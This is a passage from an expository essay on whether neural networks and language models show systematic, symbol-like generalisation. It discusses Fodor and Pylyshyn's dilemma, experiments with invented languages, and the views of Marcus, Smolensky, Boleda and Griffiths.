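which gives three blue discs, then red, blue, red. With the examples in their original order, 46 per cent of the network's answers were right, 24 per cent matched another way of grouping the words, and 30 per cent fitted no grouping at all. Shuffling the examples raised the share of right answers to 64 per cent, although their order carries no information.

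Goodale and Mascarenhas contrast this with the network's success on "blue surround blue after blue thrice", and compare it to a person who understands one sentence about introducing people but not another. The contrast is less striking than they suggest, because when every colour is blue, both groupings give six blue discs, and the network could answer correctly without parsing the phrase properly. Their results for particular colours are harder to dismiss. With the original order, the network was right 62 per cent of the time when the colour it had seen only by itself was green, but 16 per cent when it was yellow. A rule with a slot for any colour would work equally well for both.

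The network had trained only on operations that produced between two and eight discs. It could learn from examples to repeat a colour any number of times in that range, though less reliably for the higher numbers, but it could not learn to repeat one once or nine times. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without operations that produced four discs, it could not reliably repeat a colour four times. Someone who had grasped the idea of repeating something *n* times could have done this without having practised that length.

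Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, examined how new the tests were. If differences in words and colours are ignored, 179 of the 200 validation languages had the same set of operations as at least one of the 100,000 training languages. The network could not have memorised the answers, because the words and colours kept changing. But most of the tests put new words into known combinations of operations, so they provide little evidence about new combinations. Woydt and colleagues also asked the network each question ten times. In the worst language it got 41 per cent right, partly because it confused an operation meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice", which appeared in several clear examples.

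A reasoner who misreads an ambiguous example and then applies the wrong rule consistently is still systematic. Woydt and colleagues object mainly to the erratic errors, where changing only the colours in a question changes how the network groups the question's parts. Neither team tested people on the new questions, and people had made mistakes on the old ones, but they probably wouldn't have more trouble with yellow than with green.

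These failures put Lake and Baroni's network at least partly on the first side of the dilemma. However, the network was small, had a fixed vocabulary, and was trained on only one kind of task.

### Languages described in a prompt

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested general-purpose models on invented languages described in plain English, without examples. They used GPT-4o, Qwen 3 (with and without written reasoning), OLMo 2 and a base version of Llama 3, all well behind today's leading systems. Each model answered each task 50 times.

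One set of tasks tested whether models merely repeat the prompt. A prompt listed rare pairs of letters and asked for a story, either in ordinary English or in a language made of those pairs. The median share of rare pairs in GPT-4o's stories was 0.2 per cent for ordinary English and 57 per cent for the new language. Another task required models to put an irrelevant second verb, marked with the ending "-qw", beside every verb. The models chose less similar verbs when also told that the two should be unrelated in meaning.

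The hardest tasks were translations with 15 or more requirements. In one, both languages use the verb endings "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz", which mark the past, present and future respectively in the first language but the future, past and present in the second. A model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. All the models' answers were closer to the correct ones than random strings were, and Qwen with reasoning was sometimes exactly right.

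The models did much worse on a version that used mostly digits and punctuation marks, so that the right answer shared no characters with the prompt. Median scores, where 1 is a perfect match, were 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models carry out rules more easily when they can reuse familiar tokens in familiar ways. They also point out that every model scored lower on writing in rare letter pairs, which has only one main requirement, than on the double-verb tasks, which have two or three but keep ordinary English words.

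They call this comparison exploratory, and it has problems. The scores for different tasks measure different things, so a story with 57 per cent rare letter pairs is not necessarily worse than one with 80 per cent of its verbs in order. The digit version of the translation task also had a couple more requirements than the letter version. A cleaner experiment would keep the rules the same and change only the symbols. A program that stored the rules would do equally well with either set of symbols. People would probably find the unfamiliar symbols harder too, at least without pencil and paper.

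Still, a model that sometimes satisfies 15 unfamiliar requirements at once has considerable ability to recombine what it knows. The evidence from these models suggests that this ability depends on which symbols are being combined. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected networks to have an arbitrary patchwork of abilities and symbol systems to be indifferent to content, and these models seem to fit neither description.

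### What "merely implements" requires

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to using networks to implement symbol systems. They argued that if the brain's network runs a symbol system, the symbol system explains thought, and the network explains only how brain tissue runs it. This distinction matters little to whether a language model manipulates symbols, just as a calculator follows rules of arithmetic even though it is made of transistors.

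A network implements a symbolic program only if its internal states correspond to the program's symbols and its changes of state correspond to the program's steps. Giving the right answers is not enough, because the list of four sentences would then implement a grammar. Suppose the program turns "*x* thrice" into "*x x x*". Some pattern of activity has to stand for *x*, and the network has to turn it into a pattern that stands for "*x x x*". Replacing the pattern for red with the pattern for blue should then produce three blue discs, and the same should be true of every other colour. Smolensky and colleagues' hand-built network, in which each layer carries out one if-then rule, meets this requirement.

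No physical machine corresponds to its program perfectly. A computer chip treats every voltage in one range as 0 and every voltage in a higher range as 1, so variations within a range have no effect. Fodor and Pylyshyn also point out that exact rules can produce graded or random behaviour if the hardware is noisy, or if continuous quantities determine which rule applies. A network that makes occasional mistakes could therefore still implement a symbol system.

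A network's mistakes can show that it only approximates a symbol system. A program that repeats discs ignores their colour, so random hardware faults would be no more common with yellow discs, but Lake and Baroni's network did worse with yellow. Language models mix up neighbouring items in a long list and make more carrying errors in borderline cases, as if they were comparing estimates. To predict these mistakes, a researcher needs to know how the vectors are arranged or how often things occurred in training. The symbolic program predicts most of the right answers but leaves out part of what produces the behaviour.

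This third possibility weakens the dilemma but doesn't remove it. Some parts of a network may correspond to a program so closely that the difference is negligible, as in Li and Webb's networks, where exchanging two roles changed nearly every answer as predicted. There is also no agreed point at which an approximation becomes an implementation. By 1994, several researchers had offered networks that were supposed to meet the challenge without implementing a symbol system, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) says it was generally unclear whether they did.

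### Current positions

Marcus holds that standard networks lack true operations over variables. In 1998 he illustrated this view with a network that learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones, such as 1010 and 1100, which end in 0. It copies new even numbers correctly but turns 1111 into 1110. Each output unit has its own weights, and the last unit's correct output was always 0 in training, so what the other units learned about copying does not transfer to it. In the more recent case of the discs, a network that could repeat a colour eight times could not learn to repeat it nine times. Woydt and colleagues similarly conclude that consistent rule-following requires symbolic representations inside the network, although they think training may produce them.

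Marcus's account fits transformers less well than it fits the networks he criticised. Transformers use the same weights at every position, so what they learn at one position is available at the others. Some also develop attention heads that pass on abstract roles. Marcus could reply that these are not true variables because they do not work for every possible item, but people's variables may not either. If "true" means that a designer has to build the variables in, the word no longer describes what a system can do.

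Paul Smolensky holds that symbolic descriptions of a network are approximately true, much as Newton's mechanics is approximately true of objects that quantum mechanics describes more exactly. This explains why grammars describe language so well and why the exceptions are often gradual. Tensor products show how a vector can have parts without being a string of symbols. *Systematicity* reports evidence that people generalise purely by structure. It also reports simulations in which two common types of network fell short of people at this, while networks based on tensors did not.

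The main difficulty is that a network that only approximates a symbol system has no guarantee that its inferences are valid. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that this follows only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. A network that represents the phrase slightly differently in each sentence needs some way to ensure that the differences don't break the inference. Rounding each vector to the nearest symbol would ensure this, and Smolensky and colleagues' hand-built network includes a step of this kind. But the network then implements a symbol system exactly, which is the second side of the dilemma.

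Boleda sees language models as a synthesis, with nearly discrete grammar alongside distributed word meaning. The ordinary arithmetic of networks allows for both. One function that they often use is

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

When the input to a sigmoid unit rises from −0.5 to 0.5, its output rises from 0.38 to 0.62, but a rise from 6 to 7 changes the output only from 0.998 to 0.999. The same unit can therefore respond gradually or act like an on/off switch, depending on what it has learned. Boleda cites a translation network in which changing a single neuron turned a French verb from the past to the present tense, and an attention head in BERT that connects "its" with the right noun across several intervening words. An on/off response would be of little use for representing a small difference in meaning, such as that between "fast" and "swift".

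The problem is that Boleda defines "nearly discrete" broadly. A small part of the network qualifies if it has a causal role in handling one piece of linguistic information in a way that researchers can interpret. Such a part can still respond by degrees, like the plural features that accounted for only some of the difference between singular and plural verbs. Boleda acknowledges that the definition is fuzzy. She also cites an analysis of one GPT-2 model in which about 90 per cent of attention heads were involved in several unrelated tasks. Grammar is not entirely discrete either, since English allows both "a group of students is" and "a group of students are".

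Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that symbolic systems such as logic and grammar describe the problems minds have to solve, while networks are a better guide to how minds solve them. They also argue that, by the standards researchers apply to people, networks now have a comparable ability to combine ideas and produce new ones. About 67 per cent of the sentences GPT-2 writes, for example, have a grammatical structure absent from its training data. People are not perfectly systematic either, and a network trained on their mistakes can match their behaviour more closely than a purely symbolic model does. Some of the evidence comes from experiments by Lake and Taylor Webb, two of the paper's five authors.

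Goodale and Mascarenhas would answer that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was to explain why minds are systematic at all, not to match people's behaviour, mistakes included. A network trained on human writing gets much of its structure from people who are already systematic. Griffiths and colleagues accept that symbolic systems generated the training data and that networks need a great deal of it. Language models learn from trillions of words, while a person needs perhaps 10 to 100 million, and models trained on that amount are much less capable. Children must therefore bring something to language that those models lack, which might be a symbol system or a bias towards the patterns that symbol systems describe.
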